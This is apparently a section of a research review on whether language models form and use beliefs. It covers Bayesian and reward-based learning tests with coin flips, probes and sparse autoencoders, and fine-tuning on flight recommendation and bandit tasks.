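Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate a single number for each case, then used that number to predict the other answers. This worked well for the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, and much less well for weaker ones. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently, so a mismatch between their stated probabilities and their bets may reflect the wording more than the lack of a belief. The main text does not specify whether the models reasoned at length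 before answering.

Asking for a model's belief and its decision in separate conversations can also create a mismatch between them. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and collected several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. A probability stated in one conversation may therefore be a poor predictor of a decision made in another.

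A model may not settle on an answer until someone asks. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, told models to secretly pick one of ten numbers and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which number it had picked. GPT-4o changed its answer on 43% of turns, and reasoning versions of other models also changed theirs often. Keeping an arbitrary secret is harder than judging evidence that stays in the prompt, but the result suggests that a belief a model reports may not be one it held all along.

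Wording is a less convincing explanation for the failure to respond to penalties, because a simple rule applied to the models' stated confidence greatly reduced their losses. The coherence that Smolin and Wilder found does not show that the stated belief guides the decision. A patient's alarming test results could lead a model to state a high probability and to recommend screening, without either answer affecting the other. To test whether the belief affects the decision, researchers have to change the belief while keeping the evidence the same. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* attempted this by pushing the models' activations towards a different belief about the opponent. In the two-action games, the models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance.

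## Does Bayesian or reward-driven learning happen inside the network?

Even if a model's beliefs affect its choices, that doesn't show how the model forms those beliefs. A network trained to predict text might update them using something like Bayes' rule, something like the prediction errors of a Rescorla-Wagner learner, or a shortcut that gives similar answers.

### Predicting a word by inferring the topic

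Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a reason why learning to predict text could produce Bayesian behaviour at all. They suppose that every document has a hidden topic, or "concept", that shapes which words follow which. A biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. The network can't see the concept, so to predict the next word well it has to infer the concept from the words so far. The same ability would let it learn from examples in a prompt:

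p(next word | prompt) = Σ p(next word | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all the concepts, and the last factor is a posterior, the belief about the concept after reading the prompt.

In their example, GPT-3 reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", and gives the highest probability to "Polish". To see how the formula could produce this, suppose there are only two concepts, lists of nationalities and lists of occupations, with priors of 20% and 80%. Suppose also that a person's nationality follows the name with a probability of 0.6 in the first kind of list and 0.05 in the second. Each example then multiplies the odds of a nationality list by 12:

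| Examples read | Probability of a nationality list | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 16% |
| 1 | 75% | 46% |
| 2 | 97% | 59% |

Xie and colleagues proved, under strong assumptions, that such a predictor's accuracy approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states, and that the network matches the statistics of that text exactly. Each example must also reveal enough about the concept to outweigh the confusion caused by unnatural joins between examples, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi", which is rare in a biography. In their experiments, small networks trained on artificial text from such a mixture learned from examples in a prompt, and the hidden concepts were crucial to this learning.

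*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The proof also describes what an ideal predictor would output, not how a real network computes its predictions.

### Two tests with a coin

Researchers can check whether a model's predictions have properties that all Bayesian predictions must have, even though nobody can list the hidden concepts behind real text. The simplest case is a coin with a fixed but unknown bias.

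One such property is *exchangeability*, which means that a sequence of flips is equally probable in any order. An oracle that estimates the chance of heads as (heads + 1) / (flips + 2) gives heads, heads, tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. It gives tails, heads, heads the same probability, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2. Conversely, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a predictor that treats sequences of every length this way behaves as if it had a prior over the coin's bias and updated it by Bayes' rule.

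The *martingale property* means that simulating future flips doesn't change the prediction on average. After two heads, the oracle's estimate of the probability of heads is 0.75. If it simulates one more flip, heads has a 0.75 chance and would raise the estimate to 0.8, while tails has a 0.25 chance and would lower it to 0.6. The average is still 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. If a model also started at 0.75 but moved to 0.9 after simulated heads and 0.5 after simulated tails, the average would be 0.8, so its estimate would have risen on average without any new data.

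Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, so a model without it can't be exactly Bayesian about such a coin. But a model can have the property without being Bayesian. If a Rescorla-Wagner learner is updated on flips sampled from its own estimate, its average prediction error is zero, so the estimate doesn't drift. But the learner isn't exchangeable, because it gives extra weight to the latest flip. With a learning rate of 0.3 and a starting estimate of 0.5, it assigns a probability of 8.0% to heads, heads, tails and 9.5% to tails, heads, heads.

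### Models that drift

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a drug trial to illustrate the practical risk. Halfway through the trial, the company asks a language model to fill in the remaining patients' results. If the model lacks the martingale property, these generated results can shift the drug's estimated benefit even though they contain no new information.

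The models tested were Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of which has an extended reasoning mode. Each model read 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, then generated more flips. Over 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three coins. Deviations were more common over 100 flips. When the data were random numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were symptoms and diagnoses written as text.

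Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian, and their results do rule out exactly Bayesian learning. But they acknowledge that small errors accumulate in long generated sequences, which could explain why the models did worse over 100 flips than over 25. A statistical test can also detect a drift too small to make predictions much worse.

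### What does order sensitivity cost?

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exchangeable and measure how far this takes their predictions from the Bayesian ones, using KL divergence in bits. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model says 0.5 after reading the flips in one order and 0.7 after reading them in another. Each answer has a divergence of about 0.03 bits, but their average has none. In general, the average divergence for a single order equals the divergence of the averaged prediction plus a penalty for using only one order.

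Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, answering without reasoning, read 256 zeros and ones and predicted the next digit. With the digits in a single order, the models lost 0.020 and 0.011 bits respectively, where a fair coin flip carries 1 bit. Averaging over orders reduced the loss to about 0.002 and 0.001 bits, though on a slightly different measure.

After 256 symbols, almost any sensible method gives the same prediction, so shorter sequences distinguish the methods better. After four symbols, the models' averaged predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies by 0.13 to 0.15 bits. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline, because after four ones they imply that a zero is impossible. Adding one to each count before computing the frequencies nearly eliminated the difference, and this is exactly what a Bayesian with a uniform prior would do. The predictions therefore fit both a Bayesian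 and a network that counts symbols and avoids extreme predictions, and this task can't distinguish the two.

How much order worsens predictions also varies between tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Qwen2.5 7B was given eight worked examples before each question, and averaging over the order of the examples improved its predictions by only 0.002 nats. On questions based on several pieces of evidence, averaging over the order of the evidence improved Qwen's predictions by 0.104 nats per token and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.010.

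An intervention on Qwen2.5 7B gives causal evidence about the source of this sensitivity to order. Chlon and colleagues restarted the signal for each token's position at every example, without changing the weights or the text. The variation between orders fell by a factor of about 21, but the predictions got slightly worse, so making a model more exchangeable doesn't necessarily improve it. In another task, where the first example had a special role, the same change made predictions much worse.

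### Beliefs that settle down

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for drift when models answer ordinary multiple-choice questions. Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B, both trained to follow instructions, answered the same question many times in a row with only a letter and no reasoning, seeing their earlier answers each time. On a common-sense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Much of the drift disappeared when the list of earlier answers began with five that the model had given in separate conversations. Training a model to make its early predictions match its later ones also reduced the drift.

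A settled belief can still be wrong. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama's repeated answers pointed to the right option only 50% of the time without the five starter answers, and 78% of the time with them. When asked just once, the model was also right 78% of the time.

Copying earlier answers could also produce the settling. If a model gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the answers so far, the martingale property holds exactly, whatever the question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian belief.

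### Learning a coin's bias, and forgetting it

A model can update correctly and still predict badly because it started from a bad prior. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of the prior from the effect of updating. They read next-token probabilities, with no reasoning involved, from small open-weight models including Gemma 2 2B, Phi-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMoE 7B.

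Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails when completing sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Telling base models how often the coin landed on heads hardly helped, and they generally still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, especially for coins that always landed the same way. The bias may come more from the words than from any estimate of how coins land, since people usually say "heads or tails" in that order and some models split "tails" into two tokens.

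The models predicted better after seeing coin flips than after being told the odds. Three flips significantly improved Llama 3.1 8B's predictions, though even 100 did not eliminate the error. Size made little difference among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the largest often did worse than the smaller ones.

To study the updates themselves, Gupta and colleagues used a coin that changed from a 75% chance of heads to 25% after 50 of 100 flips. Ordinary Bayesian updating did not describe the models' predictions well, so the researchers added forgetting. Before each new flip is counted, the running counts of heads and tails shrink by a factor g:

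new count of heads = g × old count + 1 if the flip was heads

new count of tails = g × old count + 1 if the flip was tails

The estimate is the count of heads divided by the total. If g is 1, nothing fades and the updating is ordinary Bayesian. If g is lower, the latest flip ends up with a weight of 1 − g in the estimate. These are the fitted values for the three models that had both a base and an instruction-tuned version:

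| | g | Weight of the latest flip |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.88 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 0.49 | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 69% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.69 | 31% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 9% |

Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating that slightly discounts older flips, and they blame most of the models' errors on bad priors. That is reasonable for the base version of Llama, but not for Gemma, whose estimate depended mostly on the last flip or two. Some forgetting is sensible if a coin can change, but this coin changed only once in 100 flips.

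The equation also can't show that a model is Bayesian. Once the influence of the first few flips has faded, it is the same as the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 1 − g, so it would fit a model that learned from prediction errors equally well.

### Small networks trained on the exact problem

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested whether a network can do exact Bayesian updating at all by training small transformers on problems with known posteriors. The two main networks had about 2.7 million parameters each and made predictions without writing out intermediate steps.

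In one problem, each of 20 symbols has a secret partner, and the network sees the pairs one at a time. After 16 pairs, four partners are left, so the network should give each a probability of 25%. In the other main problem, a hidden process moves at random between five states and produces a symbol at each step. The network first reads the probabilities that govern the process, then has to use the symbols to update its estimate of the process's current state. Every sequence has new partners or new probabilities, so the network can't memorise the answers.

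Agarwal and colleagues compared the uncertainty in the network's predictions with that of the Bayesian oracle. The average difference was 0.003 bits for the partners and less than 0.0001 bits for the hidden process. The second network had trained only on 20-step sequences, but its error at 50 steps was still only 0.03 bits. A simpler network of the same size, which processed the whole sequence at once without comparing its parts, was wrong by about 0.4 bits on the hidden process at both lengths.

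The partner problem is less impressive than it sounds, because the network only has to rule out partners already taken and spread the probability evenly over the rest. The hidden process is a better test, since the correct belief changes in both directions and depends on several probabilities at once. But the near-perfect result there seems to depend on the details of the setup. In a comparison between types of network, a transformer of almost the same size had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times as large. Mamba, a type of network that works without attention, had an error of 0.024 bits. (*Attention* is the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on any earlier part of its input.)

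The researchers removed parts of the network to see which ones mattered. Removing any single layer raised the error more than tenfold. A version trained without attention in its top two layers did well up to 20 steps, but its error was 1.79 bits at 50 steps. These results are causal evidence that the network needs these parts, but the evidence about what the parts do is mostly correlational. For example, some activations lie along a curve, ordered by the uncertainty of the correct posterior. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the first layer sets out the hypotheses, the middle layers eliminate those that conflict with the evidence, and the last layers refine the probabilities.

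Gupta and colleagues found that the amount of attention a model gave to a stretch of coin flips was almost uncorrelated with the quality of its estimate. A network may still need attention to find the relevant flips, even if more attention doesn't improve the estimate.

The small transformers show what this type of network can learn, but a language model may not have learned the same thing. In theory, a network scores best in next-word training when its predictions match the Bayesian ones. But the small transformers were trained on a single problem for at least 100,000 steps, while a language model has to learn such problems from whatever its training text contains.

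### A count that the model uses

Chlon and colleagues provide more direct evidence from a full language model. They applied linear probes to Qwen2.5 7B's activations as it read zeros and ones, and recovered the number of ones and the sequence length almost perfectly. By itself this evidence is correlational, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use. The same was true of Guiomar and colleagues' analysis of GPT-OSS 20B in the button game.

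They then tested whether the model used the count. They took two prompts with different counts and copied a small, selected part of the activations from one into the other. At the two layers tested, this closed 85% to 88% of the gap between the predictions for the two prompts. Copying random parts of the same size did not close it at all. The model therefore uses an internal record of the count, or something closely tied to it. This result does not distinguish Bayesian updating from computing simple frequencies, since both need only the count from the past flips.

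### Prediction errors in Llama

For reward learning, the corresponding question is whether a language model computes prediction errors. Demircan and colleagues looked for them in Llama 3 70B, whose choices in their simplified two-step task resembled Q-learning. Q-learning uses a prediction error called the *temporal difference error*:

error = reward + d × value of the best next choice − value of the choice just made

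The number d, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Suppose going left gives no reward but leads to a state where the best choice has a value of 8. If d is 0.9 and the player had valued going left at 5, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2. The value of going left therefore rises before the player has received any reward.

Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers at each of its 80 layers, and a single number may contribute to many unrelated concepts. To separate these concepts, the researchers trained a *sparse autoencoder* for each layer, a small network that rewrites the 8,192 numbers as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared these features with the errors of a Q-learning program.

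The best-matching feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the error and jumped when rewards or routes changed unexpectedly. That correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers had picked this feature because it matched best. The interventions are stronger evidence. When the researchers set the feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and its choices became less like Q-learning. Doing the same to the feature in that layer least related to the error did not make the choices less like Q-learning. Forcing the best-matching feature to a strongly negative value also made later features match both the values and the errors less closely.

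In a second task, Llama read the moves of Q-learning programs crossing a five-by-five grid and predicted their next moves. Its predictions were better when the text showed the true rewards rather than random ones. Switching off four features that each correlated with the error at 0.75 or higher made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off unrelated features made little difference.

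In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk between 15 points in three clusters and predicted the next point. The error here came from a program that learns which points are likely to come up later, and the feature that matched it best had a correlation of 0.60. Switching that feature off reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The original 24.3% was close to the maximum, because each point leads to about four others. Llama may therefore use such errors to predict sequences in general, not only rewards.

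These interventions show that the features affect behaviour, but not that they compute prediction errors. A feature that only responded to good or surprising outcomes would also correlate with the error, and switching it off would also make the model perform worse. The comparison features may have been a weak control, because features unrelated to the error may seldom be active, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would use an equally active feature that tracks only the size of the reward. Demircan and colleagues tested one language model this way, with autoencoders trained only on these tasks. They do not know how the network would calculate the errors.

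*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "dopamine neurons" for units whose activity follows a different kind of prediction error, after the brain chemical linked to prediction errors in animals. The researchers divide a model's written solution to a problem into paragraphs and estimate its chance of success after each one by having the model finish the solution many times. If a paragraph raises that chance from 40% to 80%, the error is +0.4 without discounting. They train a probe to predict these errors from the activations. A successful probe is correlational evidence that the network registers unexpected progress on a problem, which is different from using payoffs to learn which slot machine to choose.

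## Can training make language models better at updating and exploring?

The small transformers that Agarwal and colleagues trained on a single problem came close to exact Bayesian updating, while full language models that answer without writing out their reasoning often fall well short of it. Extra training might close this gap, either by teaching a model to update better in general or by teaching it only the task it practised. Centaur's developers trained it to reproduce people's choices, including their mistakes, whereas the training described here aims for the best answer.

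### Learning what a traveller wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a flight recommendation game. In each of five rounds, a simulated traveller asks the model to choose between three flights, then reveals which one they wanted. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model is not told the traveller's preferences, so it has to infer them from the traveller's choices. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without feedback.

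Each traveller gives each flight feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and wants the flight with the highest weighted total. For example, a traveller might give price a weight of −1, duration −0.5 and every other feature 0. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, a flight with a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.9 scores −0.65, and one with a price of 0.7 and a duration of 0.1 scores −0.75, so this traveller chooses the cheaper, longer flight.

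There are 624 possible travellers, excluding the one with no preferences. The Bayesian oracle for this task, which Qiu and colleagues call the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating them as equally likely. After each round, it rules out those who would have chosen a different flight. It then averages the weights of the remaining travellers and recommends the flight that scores best on those averages.

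The researchers tested eight language models, none with an extended reasoning mode, and 720 people. These are some of the results, where guessing would score 33%:

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
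| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

The small models learned almost nothing after the first round. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* explains that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Asking Gemma 2 9B to work step by step did not help, and neither did extending the game to 30 rounds.

When the researchers gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the traveller's preferences, Gemma's accuracy was still only 38%. It was failing to turn preferences into a recommendation as well as to infer them, so any improvement from training could come from either step.

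### Why wrong guesses can teach more than right answers

Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smallest models on 6,240 example conversations, in one of two versions. In one version, the assistant in the conversation knows the traveller's preferences and always recommends the right flight. In the other, the recommendations come from the Bayesian Assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. After training on flights, the models also recommended hotels and real products from a shopping website. The table gives their accuracy after five rounds:

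| | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Flights* | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| *Hotels* | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| *Web shopping* | | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
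| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations works better than training on correct answers, even though the Assistant makes mistakes. The likely reason is that the correct answer often depends on information the model doesn't have. Suppose that 60% of the travellers who fit the evidence after two rounds would want flight 1 and 40% would want flight 2. In training on correct answers, flight 1 is rewarded in some conversations and flight 2 in others, although the evidence is the same. The Bayesian Assistant recommends flight 1 every time, so its examples show what the evidence supports and don't vary with which traveller is asking.

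In principle, a model could learn the same thing from correct answers, because predicting them as well as possible means giving flight 1 a probability of 60%, which requires computing the same posterior. But the model would need enough examples for chance to average out. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement from using more examples, so either a model needs far more than they used or this is only part of the explanation. They suggest that copying an uncertain teacher also helps a model to maintain uncertainty and update its beliefs.

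### A skill or a task?

The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with distance, price, rating and amenities as the features. Web shopping is a stronger test because the products have ordinary written descriptions, the preferences are things like "machine washable", and an exact oracle is hard to write.

Some of the improvement on these tasks may come from practice with the conversation format. Both kinds of training give that practice, so the difference between them is a better measure of what the models learned from the Bayesian Assistant. That difference is 9 to 13 percentage points for hotels and 3 to 12 for shopping. Models trained directly on shopping did better, at 81% to 84%. The models therefore learned something that applies beyond flights, but every test involved inferring what someone wants from their choices, which is useful but much narrower than Bayesian reasoning.

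The three models may not have learned the same thing either. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the traveller's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a program choose a flight from the ratings. With Gemma's ratings, the program's accuracy rose from 48% before training to 72% after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses. Qwen's own recommendations improved by 31 points, but its ratings barely improved, and the program's accuracy with them went from 34% to 36%.

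When 500 real people played the traveller, the untrained models did well immediately, probably because most people share some preferences, such as for low prices, but they didn't improve over the rounds. The trained models did improve, and those taught by the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Assistant itself. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that language models are more robust to noise. But the Assistant was at a disadvantage because it permanently rules out any set of preferences that conflicts with a single choice, so one careless choice can eliminate the person's real preferences. A Bayesian Assistant that allowed for occasional mistakes would be a fairer comparison.

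### Beliefs and choices in the trained models

A model could copy the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without sharing its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues examined the same trained models for this in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (October 2026). They used linear probes to read beliefs about the traveller from the models' activations, then compared these beliefs with the *choice policy*, the probabilities a model gives to the three flights. Their main results are for Gemma 2 9B, answering without reasoning.

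Gemma agreed with the Bayesian Assistant in 84% of cases after training on the Assistant's guesses and in 69% after training on correct answers. Changing the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either version, unlike in the Old Bailey experiment. When the Bayesian-taught version disagreed with the Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The other version's mistakes were less sensible, as it gave 48% to the second choice and 26% to the last. Both versions were overconfident, giving their chosen flight an average probability of more than 70%, compared with 46% for the Assistant.

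The probes found estimates of the traveller's preferences in both versions, from about the middle of the network onwards. The estimates were closer to the Assistant's beliefs in the Bayesian-taught version, with a KL divergence of 0.25 against 0.40. To see how well each version used its beliefs, Tsvilodub and colleagues gave the decoded beliefs to a program that chooses flights by the Assistant's rule:

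| | Agreement of the model's own choices | Agreement of a program using the model's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trained on the Assistant's guesses | 84% | 86% |
| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 69% | 78% |

The Bayesian-taught version therefore chooses about as well as its beliefs allow. On these figures, the other version's worse beliefs account for about 8 of the 15 points between the two versions, and its worse use of those beliefs accounts for about 7. The probes were trained on the correct beliefs, so they may make the models' beliefs look more accurate than they are. The results for Llama were similar, but for Qwen the program improved both versions about equally, by 7 and 6 points.

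To test whether the beliefs affect the choices, the researchers partly replaced Gemma's activations with typical ones from conversations in which the traveller strongly preferred, for example, short flights. They then checked whether Gemma's recommendation changed when it should and not otherwise. A model that never changes its answer scores 50% on this test. The Bayesian-taught version scored 77% and the other version 52%, but the researchers had picked the layers and text positions that suited the Bayesian-taught version. Llama also showed the effect, but Qwen scored close to chance.

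Gemma seems mostly to weigh all the evidence again for each recommendation, rather than updating one round at a time as the Assistant does. When the researchers restricted it to what it could carry forward from the previous round, its agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When it could read every round but couldn't carry conclusions from one to the next, agreement fell only to 68%.

### Training on bandits

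Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to explore. These models have no extended reasoning mode, but they worked step by step before each choice. They played bandits with five options and saw a summary of how often each option had been tried and its average payoff.

For imitation, the models studied 32,000 examples in which the UCB algorithm's arithmetic was written out in full. For reinforcement, they played games of 50 rounds, and the training made rewarded choices more likely. In one version the reward was simply the payoff. In another, the model earned a point whenever it chose the option UCB would have chosen, and it was free to find its own way of doing so. These are the results for the larger model in 64 games of 300 rounds:

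| | Average payoff | Chose the best option | Chose the option that looked best so far | Abandoned the best option by round 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.79 | 63% | 65% | 0% |
| Imitation of UCB | 1.05 | 81% | 96% | 6% |
| Reinforcement, payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 92% | 5% |
| Reinforcement, matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 97% | 9% |
| *UCB* | 1.04 | 81% | 95% | 5% |
| *Greedy algorithm* | 1.01 | 72% | 98% | 25% |

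Training raised the average payoff by up to a third, to about the level of UCB. Chen and colleagues warn that it also made the models greedier, so they more often gave up on the best option for good. The untrained model's perfect record in the last column means little, because it kept trying every option. The difference between 9% and UCB's 5% is only three games (six against three).

The reasoning that the model wrote is better evidence of a drift towards early exploitation. After reinforcement for matching UCB, it almost always cited a formula that looks like UCB but has a different bonus for uncertainty:

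UCB's bonus = C × √(ln t / n)

the model's bonus = C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

With C set to 0.5, UCB's bonus for an option with two tries is 0.70 at round 50 and 0.84 at round 300, so a neglected option eventually gets another chance. With the same C, the model's bonus for that option stays at 0.37 however long the game lasts, so an option that starts badly may never get another try.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward. UCB takes the best-looking option in more than 80% of the first 50 rounds, and more often later, so a model can earn most of the reward for imitating it by choosing greedily. The rare exploratory choices have little influence on training. Greedy play did no visible harm in 300 rounds, but a model that abandons the best option loses more reward the longer the game lasts.

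The trained models could handle games six times as long as their training games, and mostly handled a different kind of payoff too. However, a model trained to imitate UCB on bandits paying 1 or nothing made systematic arithmetic errors when payoffs could be negative, and its choices often did not follow from its calculations. This suggests that the learning can be narrow. Models that were rewarded for matching UCB's choices, but left to find their own method, did better. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve when its reward depended on how good the chosen option was, but it did learn from UCB's decisions.

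### Exploring without training

Raising a model's temperature makes its words more varied, but its actions may stay the same or stop making sense. Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, describe a method that varies the actions directly and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It has three steps:

1. The model lists up to 20 possible actions.
2. A program scores each action by how probable the model finds its words, with a penalty if some words are much less probable than others.
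3. The program draws an action using the softmax rule, where a lower inverse temperature means more exploration.

They tested Llama 3.1 8B on the five-button task from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. In 500 rounds, a player who never finds the best button has a regret of 100. Llama's regret was 90 at temperature 0, where it apparently settled on a worse button in 18 of 20 games. Regret fell to 34.6 at a temperature of 1.5 and to 28.7 with DORA, compared with 25.7 for Thompson sampling and 17.6 for UCB.

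DORA's advantage over a high temperature is therefore modest on this task. The inverse temperature also rose from 0 to 40 over the game on a fixed schedule, so the program, rather than the model, controlled when to explore.

In text adventures, the model chooses when to explore and how widely, and the program removes actions the model has already tried in the same situation. In cooking games from the TextWorld collection, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 45% with DORA and 31% with the best of five prompting methods. The scores were 50% and 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, 74% and 62% for Mistral Small 22B, and 71% and 67% for Llama 3.1 70B. Qwen got only 15% when it picked at random from the same kind of list, so the way DORA scores the options matters as well as their variety. In Jericho, a collection of long interactive stories, every method scored below 6% and DORA was never the best.

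Gurjar and colleagues tested no models with extended reasoning. DORA also needs the probabilities of the model's words, which most commercial models don't provide.

### Training the belief or the decision

Exploration aside, a bad decision can come from a wrong probability or from a failure to act on a right one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the two separately:

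total regret = belief loss + optimisation residual

Belief loss is the extra expected loss from deciding based on the model's stated probability instead of the true one. The residual is the further change in expected loss when the model's decision doesn't follow its stated probability. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 3 and a missed case has a loss of 7, so acting is best when the probability of a case is above 30%. The true probability is 40%, and the model says 20%. Acting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and not acting has an expected loss of 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The stated probability implies not acting, so the belief loss is 1.0. If the model acts anyway, the residual is −1.0 and the total regret is zero.

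Models received tables of past cases with up to five yes-or-no features and gave a probability and a decision for a new case. GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort made no errors with zero or one feature. With five features, its total regret was 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.034 without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the residual from 0.019 to 0.005 but left belief loss almost unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well with and without reasoning.

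Much of the remaining belief loss may not be an error. In these tables, the outcome depended only on how many features were present, but the prompt didn't say so, and a model could reasonably look for past cases with exactly the same features instead. When Sun and colleagues used the frequency among exact matches as the right answer, the regret of GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell to about zero.

They then used reinforcement to train Qwen3-8B, which could reason briefly before answering. The training rewarded accurate probabilities, good decisions, or both. Here are the changes on a hail forecasting task, where the model also had to decide whether to issue a warning. Negative numbers are improvements:

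| Training | Belief loss | Total regret, decision in a separate chat | Total regret, decision after stating a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities only | −0.125 | −0.024 | −0.111 |
| Decisions only | −0.020 | −0.184 | −0.032 |
| Separate examples of both | −0.136 | −0.159 | −0.123 |
| A probability, then a decision that fits it | −0.136 | −0.008 | −0.122 |

Training on probabilities alone made the model's hail estimates much more accurate, but this hardly affected its warnings unless its own estimate was in the context. Training on decisions alone greatly improved the warnings but barely improved the stated probabilities. Training on both separately produced good probabilities and good warnings. Training the model to follow its stated probability helped only when it had just stated one. The results for clinical notes were broadly similar.

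The hail task is weak evidence of improved reasoning. The correct probabilities came from an expert-built model of Colorado weather whose numbers weren't in the prompt, so Qwen could not have calculated them. Training probably taught it which weather conditions tend to go with hail. Sun and colleagues trained a separate version for each subject and left transfer between subjects to future work. The improvements did carry over to costs not used in training, and in the clinical task some also carried over to decisions with a third option, deferring.

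### Training or tools?

For problems with a known formula, a tool is usually the better choice. Filbry and colleagues found that updating was nearly exact in models that could reason at length, and in Gemini 2.5 Pro on harder problems when it could run code. The trained bandit players did about as well as UCB, which takes only a few lines of code. Gemma was 78% accurate on flights, compared with 81% for the Bayesian Assistant, even when its training also included the Assistant's estimates of the traveller's preferences.

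However, a tool is limited by the information the model gives it. When a program chose flights from the preferences a model stated, accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for untrained Gemma and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma gained much more from training. A reasoning model with code could do more by writing the whole Bayesian Assistant, but it would first have to guess that travellers' preferences work like weighted sums. Neither flight study tested this.

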